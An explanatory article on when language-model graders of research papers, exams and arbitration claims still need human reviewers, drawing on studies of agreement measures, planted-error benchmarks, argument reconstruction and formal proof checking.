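# When Arguments Graded by Language Models Still Need Human Reviewers

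## What a language-model grader does and where a human can come in

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can evaluate written arguments as well as produce them. Conference organisers, exam researchers and arbitration bodies have tried them on research papers, law exams and legal claims. Here, *grader* means a model used this way, and *reviewer* means a person. Whether a reviewer still has to look at the argument when the stakes are high varies, partly because graders produce different things and partly because people can enter the process at different points.

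Much of the interest in language-model graders comes from the volume of work to review. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review a report written by a grader, without a score or recommendation.

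### From prompt to output

A grader receives a single text containing the instructions, the argument and usually a rubric, which lists what earns credit and how much. The text sometimes includes an example of a good answer. The model generates a reply, and ordinary software extracts the score or decision from it. Many such systems involve no training on marked scripts, and a general-purpose model is given the rubric in its prompt. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, counts the flexibility and expected savings of this method as a major attraction, but notes that the same script may get a different mark on a second run.

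A language-model grader's scores depend heavily on what is in its prompt. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) gave six graders the question, the rubric and an answer for 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and had them assign each criterion one of the levels defined in the rubric. He then cut down the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and lowered agreement between the graders from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that it makes no difference which grader marks the script. Most of the judgement had therefore come from the exam board. A research paper or a philosophical argument has no official answer to put in the prompt.

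The instructions also determine what the grader returns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: scoring one text, choosing the better of two, and scoring a text against a reference answer. Its sample prompt for scoring one text calls for step-by-step reasoning, then a whole number from 1 to 10. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instructed its graders to return one letter, A or B, with no explanation.

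A grader can produce a *critique* (objections in words), a *score* (a number on a scale) or a *verdict* (a decision with consequences, such as accept or fail), but producing one doesn't mean it will produce the others. Even when a critique comes with a score, the critique may not explain the score. Williamson cites research showing that a model's written reasons may not match the process that produced the score.

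### Why a good objection does not settle the decision

Suppose a paper claims that a tutoring scheme raises test results. The grader's critique is that the tutored pupils started the year with higher marks than the comparison group. The critique is true, anyone can confirm it from the paper's table, and the author will want to know about it. Should the journal reject the paper for this reason?

The editor's decision depends on whether the gain remains after adjusting for starting marks, how much of the conclusion depends on that comparison, and how much weakness the journal tolerates. The objection includes none of this information, so three sensible editors could agree with it and still decide differently. One could accept the paper, another could ask for a new analysis, and the third could reject it.

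Some of the missing information lies outside the paper. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the reviewer guidelines of the association that runs it. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. Nobody had told the models what acceptance rate to aim for, so some of the gap may be due to the missing target rather than bad reading. All six models are now old. A newer one might rank the papers much better, but someone would still need to tell it how selective to be.

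A grader can also give a high score to an answer that should fail because of one serious error. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a Polish test on the exam for the public-procurement appeals board. The grader had the official marking criteria and a correct solution, and it gave each of three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given the same texts between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors. Three texts are a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that the grader added up points criterion by criterion without letting any single error decide the result.

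### What counts as high-stakes

An evaluation is high-stakes when its errors seriously harm the author or others, or are hard to reverse. Whether anyone can appeal belongs in the definition because it affects how many errors get reversed.

A wrongly rejected paper costs its author months, but the author can usually submit it elsewhere. A wrongly accepted one is harder to undo, since other people build on it and the author has no reason to complain. (Appeals in general catch errors in one direction only. Few students contest a mark that is too high.)

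A student can lose a university place because of an exam mark, and the place may be gone by the time the mark changes. In England, students can formally challenge exam marking and secure a review, which Ofqual (2026) calls a basic principle. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head told MPs this system would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the primary marker.

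Arbitration shows why the amount of money at stake is, alone, a poor guide to whether a case needs human review. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued only on documents. *International Arbitration*, a note on the service by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the typical case as low in value. But the award is final and binding, and courts reopen arbitral awards only on narrow grounds, so a mistake in a small dispute may well be permanent.

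### Five places for a person

People can have at least five roles alongside a grader. Williamson gives nearly the same list for exam marking, drawing partly on international guidelines for computer-based testing.

| Arrangement | What a person reads | What "human review is necessary" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No human | Nothing | Nobody should use this arrangement |
| Audit of a sample | A share of the cases | Without people, nobody knows how often the grader is wrong |
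| Review of flagged cases | The cases that a rule picks out | The grader cannot handle some cases, and the rule can find them |
| Independent reading | Every argument, without the grader's output | One reading is too few, however good |
| Decision with the report in hand | Every argument and the grader's report | A person has to make each decision |

People who say human review is necessary may want auditors to read 50 scripts in 1,000 or examiners to read all 1,000. The difference matters a great deal to candidates, because under the first arrangement 950 of the scripts would have no human reader.

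Each way of including a person has a weakness. An audit protects the exam more than it protects any one student, because most students never have a person read their script. Williamson also asks whether every script needs marking again if the auditor finds a bad mark that nobody can explain. Flagging hands a case to a person under a rule fixed in advance, which is called *deferral*. It helps only if the rule catches the cases that the grader gets wrong, so it misses mistakes that show no warning sign. Williamson also worries about fairness, because people and graders would in practice apply slightly different criteria to different candidates.

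A reviewer who reads a response without seeing the grader's judgement avoids anchoring, the pull of a judgement already seen. Someone who can weigh a human mark against a machine's must then settle any disagreements. A reviewer who sees the grader's report before deciding is fully exposed to anchoring, and Williamson expects no gain in efficiency if a person reviews every response.

The arbitration service uses this last arrangement. The parties check the grader's summaries and its analysis of the case, and the grader drafts an award. According to AAA, a human arbitrator then reviews the analysis, revises it if needed and issues the award. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35–45%. The parties lose little if those savings come from sorting and summarising documents, but if they come from the arbitrator reading less of the file, the human review is less thorough than the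 label suggests.

### Measuring a grader against people

Researchers test a grader by comparing its output with a *reference rating*, which is a human rating or, where one exists, a known answer. The usual measures assess different things, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another.

**Correlation** measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose a reviewer gives four essays 2, 5, 8 and 11 points, and the grader gives them 5, 8, 11 and 14. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every score is three points too high. If the pass mark is 4, the grader has passed an essay that the reviewer failed. Nagl notes that in law exams, too, this kind of error doesn't affect a ranking but can decide who passes. A stricter measure, the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, also accounts for the constant gap and is 0.77 for these four essays.

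For yes-or-no verdicts, take 100 papers, of which reviewers consider 20 fatally flawed.

| | Grader flags the paper | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find a fatal flaw | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Reviewers find none | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Grader and reviewers agree on 84 papers. That sounds good until one notices that a grader which passed everything would agree on 80. **Chance-corrected agreement** deals with this. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is

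$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each side handed out its flags at random. The grader flags 24% of papers and the reviewers 20%, so $p_e = 0.24 \times 0.20 + 0.76 \times 0.80 = 0.656$, and kappa is about 0.53. The grader that passes everything gets 0.

The **detection rate** is the share of flawed papers that the grader flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound papers that it flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. These two rates are the most useful for estimating how much work is left for people, but only when combined with how common flaws are. At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 papers were flawed, the grader would flag 35 of them along with about 119 sound papers. More than three in four flags would be wrong, and the grader would miss 15 flawed papers.

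### Reliability and validity

All of these numbers measure agreement, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement between repeated or different ratings shows *reliability*, but it doesn't establish *validity*, which is whether the ratings measure the quality they are supposed to measure.

A grader can be consistent without being able to tell good answers from bad, for example by giving every answer 85%. For six of Lin's questions, the exam boards had published no rubric, and the graders gave nearly every answer much the same mark. These were also the questions on which their marks varied least when they graded the same answer again. Lin had no human ratings to compare with, so he checked the ends of the scale instead. Blank answer sheets scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. These checks rule out gross error but don't show that the marks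 in between are right.

Human ratings are a tougher test. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had twelve openly available models pick the better of two arguments on the same topic. The models changed their answer across three runs in at most 7.75% of cases, but the best model's agreement with human choices reached a kappa of only 0.493. That figure is hard to interpret because only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second would have chosen differently.

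Human graders are also unreliable, sometimes seriously so. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, and the reliability of the average of all 17 grades was 0.96. A language-model grader that disagrees with one professor may therefore be wrong, or it may be closer to the grade the whole panel would have given.

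Even near-perfect agreement would not prove validity. Williamson reports a warning from testing specialists that people and machines can produce highly correlated scores based on different features of a text. If the grader's marks depend on vocabulary and the examiner's depend on reasoning, the two will match as long as good reasoners also write well, but they will differ on an essay that is fluent but poorly reasoned.

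### Necessary for what?

"Necessary" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, a person may be necessary for a *correct* result, meaning that the verdicts would be worse without one. This is an empirical claim that can be true for only some kinds of argument and can stop being true when a better model arrives.

Or a person may be needed to make the result *legitimate*, meaning that the people subject to it have reason to accept it as properly made. Even a language-model grader that never made a mistake would not satisfy German examination law, which, as Nagl sets it out, requires the examiner to read every script personally, evaluate it independently, and reconsider the grade in person if the candidate raises a substantiated objection.

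An arrangement can satisfy one sense without satisfying the other. A good sample audit might keep errors rare even though no person reads most candidates' work. If an arbitrator signs every draft award unchanged, the parties get a human decision, but the arbitrator hasn't corrected any errors.

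## Structural checks and substantive judgement

The critique in the tutoring example rested on a *structural check*, meaning one that a person can settle from the text, its sources and stated rules. The editors needed *substantive judgement* to decide what to do with the paper. This kind of judgement covers whether a contestable premise is acceptable, how much an objection matters, and whether a contribution is new and important.

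If language model graders did structural checks reliably, human reviewers could skip them and spend their time on substantive judgements. How many checks reviewers can skip depends on how cleanly structural checks can be separated from substantive judgements, and on how many structural faults the graders miss.

### The parts of an argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), divided an argument into six parts. The *claim* is what the author wants the reader to accept, and the *grounds* are the facts that support it. The *warrant* is the general rule that connects the grounds to the claim, and the *backing* is whatever supports that rule. A *qualifier* such as "probably" indicates the strength of the claim, and a *rebuttal* gives circumstances in which the claim would fail. Authors often leave out the warrant because they expect readers to supply it.

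Toulmin's scheme identifies the parts of an argument without rating them. For ratings, many researchers use a taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) summarises its 15 dimensions. An argument is logically good when its premises are acceptable (worth believing), relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. Persuasiveness is a separate dimension, as is how well the argument helps settle a disagreement, which includes rebutting counterarguments.

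Acceptability requires substantive judgement. Under the full definition, raters should accept a premise if they rationally think it is true or see no reason to doubt that it may be true, so two raters who know different things can both follow the definition and disagree. Relevance is closer to a structural check. Sufficiency involves both, because a missing step is visible in the text, but how much evidence is enough depends on the field and on how serious an error would be.

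Many tests of graders don't measure these qualities separately. In one version of their experiment, Ocampo and colleagues told the graders to consider acceptability, relevance and sufficiency before choosing the logically better of two arguments, but recorded only the final choice. When a grader and a crowdworker disagreed, nobody could tell whether the disagreement was about a missing step or the truth of a premise.

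### One argument, checked twice

Suppose a resident sends the city council this argument, in which Norhaven is an invented city:

1. The city should abolish bus fares.
2. In the year after Norhaven abolished its fares, bus journeys there rose by 30%.
3. Norhaven's passenger survey shows that most of the extra journeys replaced car trips.
4. Abolishing fares would therefore cut traffic here.
5. It would not burden residents, since the buses would be free.
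6. No other use of the money would do the city as much good.

A structural check turns up at least three faults. Sentences 2 and 3 are about Norhaven and sentence 4 is about this city, but no premise connects them. Sentence 5 equivocates by using "free" in two senses. Passengers would pay no fare, but residents would escape the burden only if the service cost nobody anything, and according to sentence 6 it costs money. The grader needs the survey itself to check sentence 3. If the survey asked people how often they took the bus but never how they had travelled before, the citation does not support the sentence. A council officer could confirm all three faults in an afternoon.

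The author now repairs the argument's three faults. She adds that the two cities are alike in size and car ownership, cites a second survey that did ask about earlier travel, and limits sentence 5 to the claim that passengers won't pay. Even with these repairs, the council still doesn't know whether to abolish fares.

One reason is that the new premise may be false, or true but irrelevant. Norhaven's buses may have been half empty, while this city's are full at rush hour. Another is that the evidence may give the conclusion little support even if it is all true. If buses carry 5% of the city's trips and cars carry 70%, a 30% rise in bus journeys equals 1.5% of all trips. Even if every new bus journey replaced a car trip, the share of trips by car would fall only from 70% to 68.5%.

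Whether the benefit is worth the lost fares depends on what else the council could buy and how much it cares about residents who can't afford the bus now, who are left out of the argument. A grader with the right figures can do the arithmetic and list the alternatives, but two councillors could accept all of that and still vote on opposite sides.

### Hard cases

Noticing that the bus argument lacks a premise is a structural check, but supplying the premise takes interpretation. Both "This city would respond much as Norhaven did" and "People leave their cars wherever fares disappear" would connect the sentences, but the second is far stronger and probably false. A grader that attributes the second to the author can easily refute it, and she can fairly reply that she never said it.

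Gaps like this are common. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a model write out the premises of 3,175 arguments, and the model classed about 41% of those premises as unstated. In short arguments from the 2010 edition of a debaters' handbook, the share was about half. A grader that checks such an argument is therefore checking many sentences that it wrote itself.

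Validity causes a different difficulty because it doesn't require true premises. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All charges are theft, bus fares are charges, so bus fares are theft" is valid. Any argument that merely repeats its premise as its conclusion is also valid.

Validity is also easy to achieve. Ryu and colleagues explain that an author can make any argument valid by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Adding that sentence to the bus argument would make it pass a validity check without improving it, because the whole dispute would then be about the new premise, and someone would still have to judge whether to accept it. Most good empirical arguments, however, are invalid as stated, because they make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. A grader that failed every invalid argument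 would therefore fail most scientific arguments.

Vague rules also make it harder to separate structural checks from substantive judgement. The same checklist may include "Does the paper give the number of runs?", which can be answered from the text, and "Does the paper discuss its limitations adequately?", which requires a judgement about what is adequate.

An early trial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran into this problem. In 2024, the conference let authors have a grader check their answers to its required checklist on research standards before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports that authors submitted 234 papers to the grader and that over 70% of those surveyed found it useful. The most common complaints were inaccuracy and excessive strictness. Better models have probably reduced the inaccuracy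 since then, but strictness is harder for them to fix because the grader has to pick a threshold when a rule doesn't specify how much is enough. The researchers also found that made-up justifications could raise the grader's scores.

### Rebuilding an argument by machine

Ryu and colleagues built a program, GAAR, that separates the mechanical part of reconstructing an argument from the interpretation. A language model first looks for fallacies, because the reconstruction of a fallacious argument must preserve the fallacy. It then lists the premises and the conclusion and translates them into formal logic. A solver, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, checks whether the premises imply the conclusion. The model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is faithful to the original, meaning accurate, complete and free of surplus premises. If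 the reconstruction is invalid or unfaithful, the model tries again with feedback.

GAAR produced a valid reconstruction 100% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and 81% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Both models date from late 2025 and worked from a prompt alone. GAAR's result is less impressive than it sounds, because the program normally keeps trying until the solver accepts a reconstruction.

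An earlier version of the program also reached 100%, but its reconstructions were often wrong. It had been built for reviews of AI papers and assumed that every argument was deductive and free of fallacies, so it often misrepresented arguments that weren't. A typical distortion is to turn "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" into a premise about all medicines. When a model compared the two versions' reconstructions for faithfulness, the earlier version won only 21% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

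GPT-5.2, without a solver, won 49% of its faithfulness comparisons with GAAR. The solver and repeated attempts therefore improved validity considerably over the best prompted model, but barely improved faithfulness. The faithfulness judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that ran GAAR. Ryu and colleagues found that its choices matched human ones about 90% of the time. The solver's result is virtually certain for the reconstruction it checks, but judging whether that reconstruction matches the author's argument still requires reading the original text.

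### Scores on 46 argument tasks

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, offer a wider comparison. They collected 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets and ran eleven models on them. For most tasks they used the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. These are its averages when the prompt included four worked examples:

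| Skill | Typical task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing perspective | Is this claim for or against the proposal? | 0.664 |
| Mining arguments | Does this sentence attack or support that one? | 0.597 |
| Reasoning about arguments | Which fallacy is this? Which warrant fits? | 0.560 |
| Assessing quality | Which of these two arguments is better? | 0.477 |

Quality comes last, which fits the idea that graders are weaker on substantive judgement. Using a larger model also raised quality scores less than reasoning scores. In three model families where the larger version had at least four times as many parameters as the smaller, reasoning scores rose by 0.066 to 0.148 and quality scores by at most 0.062.

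The averages are a weak basis for dividing work between graders and people, though. The tasks differ in how many labels a model must choose from, and choosing among 13 fallacies is harder than choosing between two warrants for reasons unrelated to substance. The human labels for quality are also more open to dispute, which may explain some of the shortfall. Scores also vary widely among the structural tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 0.867 at spotting personal attacks but 0.212 at marking where the argumentative passages in a web text begin and end, a task that counted only exact matches. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its average on the reasoning tasks from 0.556 to 0.465.

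A structural check can be very hard. It is structural because the text and its sources can show who is right when two people disagree about the result.

### Scoring attacks instead of quality

Another approach is to rank arguments without asking graders about their quality. In *GRASP*, Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) have a grader rate only how strongly one argument undermines another, from 0 to 1, for every pair of arguments in a debate. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a ranking.

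The formula measures a property that Misra and colleagues call *structural sufficiency*. In its yes-or-no form, an argument has this property if every argument that attacks it is itself under attack. The graded form can be written as

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1 + \beta \times \text{defence}}{1 + \alpha \times \text{attack}}$$

The program calculates the attack on an argument by multiplying each attacker's strength by the weight of its attack and adding up the results. It calculates the defence in the same way from the arguments that attack the attackers. Strong attackers lower the score and strong defenders raise it. The program starts every argument at 1 and recalculates until the numbers settle. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.6.

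Someone claims that free buses would cut traffic, and someone else objects that the buses are already full, with an attack strength of 1. Nobody has attacked the objection, so it keeps a strength of 1, and the claim falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A third person then replies to the objection that the city has ordered sixty more buses, again with an attack strength of 1. The objection drops to 0.5, and the claim rises to (1 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.5), or about 1.07.

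Misra and colleagues tested the method with six graders on 300 debates written entirely by other models. When the graders ranked the arguments directly, any two graders typically agreed on the order of about two-thirds of the pairs of arguments. When they used the formula, they agreed on about four-fifths. Giving graders the definition of structural sufficiency but still asking for a direct ranking raised agreement only slightly when the arguments had been written independently, and nearly eliminated it when each debate had unfolded over ten turns.

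This is a gain in reliability, and some of it probably comes from averaging. A debate with 40 arguments has 1,560 ordered pairs, so one odd answer from a grader hardly changes the ranking. The gain doesn't show that the scores are valid. The formula would give the same 1.07 if the city had never ordered the buses, as long as the grader thought the reply undermined the objection. An argument that nobody attacks also counts as sufficient, however poor it is. In a debate on giving young voters extra weight, one argument claimed that blockchain voting platforms would keep the system secure. The formula ranked it in the top three of 40 for every grader, but the same graders placed it between 17th and 39th when they ranked the arguments directly. The arguments attacking it were weak, perhaps because few of the other arguments dealt with voting software.

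Misra and colleagues present their scores as separate from persuasiveness, and the scores did not predict it in a test on 5,717 online debates with audience votes. The method picked the more convincing side 49% of the time, and the correlation with the margin of victory was -0.009. But in this test RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, replaced the six graders in scoring the attacks. If RoBERTa scored them badly, the test could have produced this result even if sound structure does persuade people.

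### Errors planted in research papers

To measure how many structural faults graders miss, researchers usually plant the faults themselves so that they know the total. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes an early test in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 errors that researchers had inserted in papers, about as many as human reviewers found. In another test, on 15 short medical articles, GPT-4 struggled with major problems, such as a title that did not match the contents, and dwelt on typing errors.

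The largest recent test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), used 623 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Two models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. Each error had to be conceptual, fit its surroundings and be detectable from the text alone, so finding it is almost by definition a structural check. Xi and colleagues then discarded errors that the inserting model rated too easy or could find in a fresh session. The finished benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each, 448 by Gemini and 265 by GPT 5. Some of the original papers appear in both sets. Researchers examined a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 to be real scientific errors.

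Five graders received the papers as PDFs and returned up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance. A grader succeeded if any of its passages pointed to the planted error.

| Grader | Found by its first passage | By its first three | By all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
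| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may well find more errors. The figures also understate what the 2025 models could do, because the benchmark contains only errors that survived every filtering step. At the last step, GPT 5 looked for 1,358 of its own errors, after the easiest had been removed, and found slightly more than half.

GPT 5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper, and a reviewer who checked them all would read about 22 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may have pointed to real weaknesses, but the benchmark could not count them.

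One run of a grader is not a thorough search either. The benchmark includes 265 of GPT 5's own errors, which were added because GPT 5 had missed them, yet it found 31% of them in the main test. A more lenient matching rule explains some of this difference, and chance probably explains some too. If chance did play a part, running the grader several times would find more errors and produce more passages to check.

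The wording of the question also matters. In the study with 13 papers, GPT-4 did worse when asked for a general review, so Xi and colleagues asked the graders to look for errors. The position of an error may matter too. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) separates errors visible within one section from those a reader can find only by comparing sections, much as a reader has to compare sentences 5 and 6 of the bus argument.

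Even so, human reviewers are not a safe fallback for structural checks. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into reports of clinical trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. A reviewer's failure to report errors is therefore poor evidence that a paper is sound. The errors differed from those in FLAWS, so comparing the detection rates can't show whether people or graders are better at finding errors.

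### From planted errors to natural ones

A grader's performance on planted errors may be a poor guide to how well it catches the mistakes authors make, which are the ones a journal needs to find. There are reasons to expect it to do either better or worse on these natural errors.

A planted error can be easier to find than a real one because the rest of the paper was written without it. If someone changes an assumption in section 3, a proof in the appendix may still use the old one, and the grader can notice the clash. An author who makes a real mistake usually carries it through the whole paper. Xi and colleagues tried to limit such clashes by letting the models alter several passages to plant one error. The researchers who examined the sample saw no surface inconsistencies, but a subtler clash could still have helped a grader.

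The filter works in the opposite direction because FLAWS excluded easy cases by design. A real submission may contain faults that any competent grader would catch, such as a total that doesn't match its column.

Some natural errors cannot be found by checking the text. A researcher may have mislabelled the samples, left out the trials that failed, or invented the data, and the paper may still be consistent. A benchmark of this type cannot include such errors, because it requires that errors be detectable from the text alone.

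FLAWS also doesn't measure how often graders raise false alarms on sound papers, because every paper in it contained a planted error. A grader that returns eight or nine passages for a flawed paper may return just as many for a sound one.

Testing graders directly on natural errors is difficult. Researchers have used withdrawn papers, but Xi and colleagues point out that the withdrawal notes are often ambiguous and may not identify the error. A withdrawn paper may also contain other errors, so a grader that correctly finds one of those appears to be wrong. One group checked such cases by hand and ended up with a much smaller set of 91 errors in 83 papers.

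In FLAWS, all five graders found fewer of the errors planted by GPT 5 than of those planted by Gemini. GPT 5 itself found 31% of its own and 44% of Gemini's. The ranking of the graders barely changed. Since detection rates differed this much between two models' errors, they could differ even more for errors made by human authors, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real errors that GPT 5 would catch. The ranking is probably more reliable, which makes planted errors more useful for choosing a grader than for deciding whether a reviewer can skip the check.

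### When a program can check the proof

Mathematics is the one field where a machine can check an argument's structure almost completely. In the proof assistant Lean, the author writes the definitions, the statement and each step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms, barring a bug in the checker. The reader doesn't need to trust the author, whether that is a person or a language model.

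A reviewer must still check whether the formal statement expresses what the author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants a theorem about all real numbers $x$ with $x^2 > 0$ and types $x^2 < 0$ by mistake. No real number satisfies that condition, so any conclusion follows from it, and Lean will accept a valid proof of a theorem that applies to no numbers. Definitions can also mislead people who don't know them. For example, Lean's standard library sets any number divided by zero equal to zero. This is the same problem of faithfulness that arises in argument reconstruction, except that here validity is no longer in doubt.

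A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. The statement and definitions may fill one page and the proof hundreds, and a reader who understands that page knows what has been proved. A reviewer of the bus argument can't skip nearly as much, because its main premises are about how people travel, which no set of axioms settles.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows what formal proof checking leaves for mathematicians to do. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released to the public, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so someone needs to check their reasoning in the ordinary way. A reader of the manuscripts with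 Lean proofs can start from the statement of the result.

Lean can't show which of the 722 deserve attention. It checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by the same rules as a proof of a famous conjecture. Judging whether a theorem is new requires knowing what others have already published, and its importance depends on what mathematicians want to understand or can build on it.

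## How well graders judge contested arguments

A program like Lean can settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but no comparable tool exists for deciding whether a city should abolish bus fares, whether people have free will, or which voting system is best. Researchers who want to test a grader's substantive judgement on such questions therefore have to compare it with human judgement, and the humans often disagree with one another.

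Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to reduce that disagreement by asking experts how good particular objections are, rather than which conclusions are true.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

They study what they call *conceptual questions*. A question is conceptual if nobody can look up or measure the answer, no method for finding it is widely accepted, and people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most philosophical questions fit this definition, but whether a chemical causes cancer does not, because experiments can answer it.

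Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever produces the most total welfare. Bob could object that our intuitions about some cases, such as the trolley problem, seem to depend on more than consequences. Or he could object that the theory has problems when total welfare is infinite. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the objection from intuition is more central and the objection from infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the objection from infinity hardly matters if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases.

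Objections are easier to rate in context. An objection may be strong against a two-line statement of utilitarianism and weak against a book that answers it, so raters need to know which text it is aimed at. Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't prove their approach is sound in theory. They point out that although philosophers have settled few of their large debates, opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

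A 2025 dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946, and five other people each rated between 25 and 211. Rating a short critique of a short text took 5 to 15 minutes.

The researchers made the test harder by deliberately adding model-written critiques on which their best graders disagreed. But the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, so a grader could do fairly well by recognising who had written a critique, without following the argument.

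### Seven ratings for each critique

Each critique receives seven ratings between 0 and 1.

| Rating | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the text suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what the critique means? |
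| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Correctness and strength are separate because a true objection may not weaken the argument. For example, someone proposes a policy because of one advantage, and a critic replies that the policy could have disadvantages without naming any. The reply is true, but the proposer would already have known it. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in" and give it a strength of 0.

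Strength and centrality are harder to separate. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an important criterion. The critic is right that it fails the criterion but wrong that the criterion is important. One rater takes the target to be "approval voting is good" and gives the critique a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.2. Another takes the target to be "approval voting meets this criterion" and gives it a centrality of 0.2 and a strength of 1. The raters agree about the critique but split their judgment differently between the two scores.

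Multiplying the two ratings removes this difference, since both raters get 0.2. The product means that someone who found the original text completely convincing should lower their confidence in it by about a fifth after reading the critique.

To compare a grader with an expert, Cooper and colleagues calculate a *loss*, which is 0 when the two give identical ratings and grows as they move apart. With $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the grader's rating and the expert's, it is

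$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{loss} = {} & 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{strength}\times\text{centrality}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} \\
& + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the expert gave the critique a clarity rating below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, each with a weight of 0.5, because an expert who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably rate its strength.

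Cooper and colleagues also use a *ranking error*, which does not depend on how generous a grader is. They take two critiques of the same text and check whether the grader prefers the one the expert preferred. If it doesn't, the error is the gap between the expert's two overall ratings, so reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 counts far more than reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

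Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can imply a moral conclusion, or that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". One text in the dataset claims to do it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. According to the text, both premises are factual, because one is that a person holds certain beliefs and the other is that her beliefs are true.

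One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 contains the word but doesn't claim that anyone ought to do anything. It could be true in a world without moral obligations, just as "Tom believes in ghosts" can be true in a world without ghosts.

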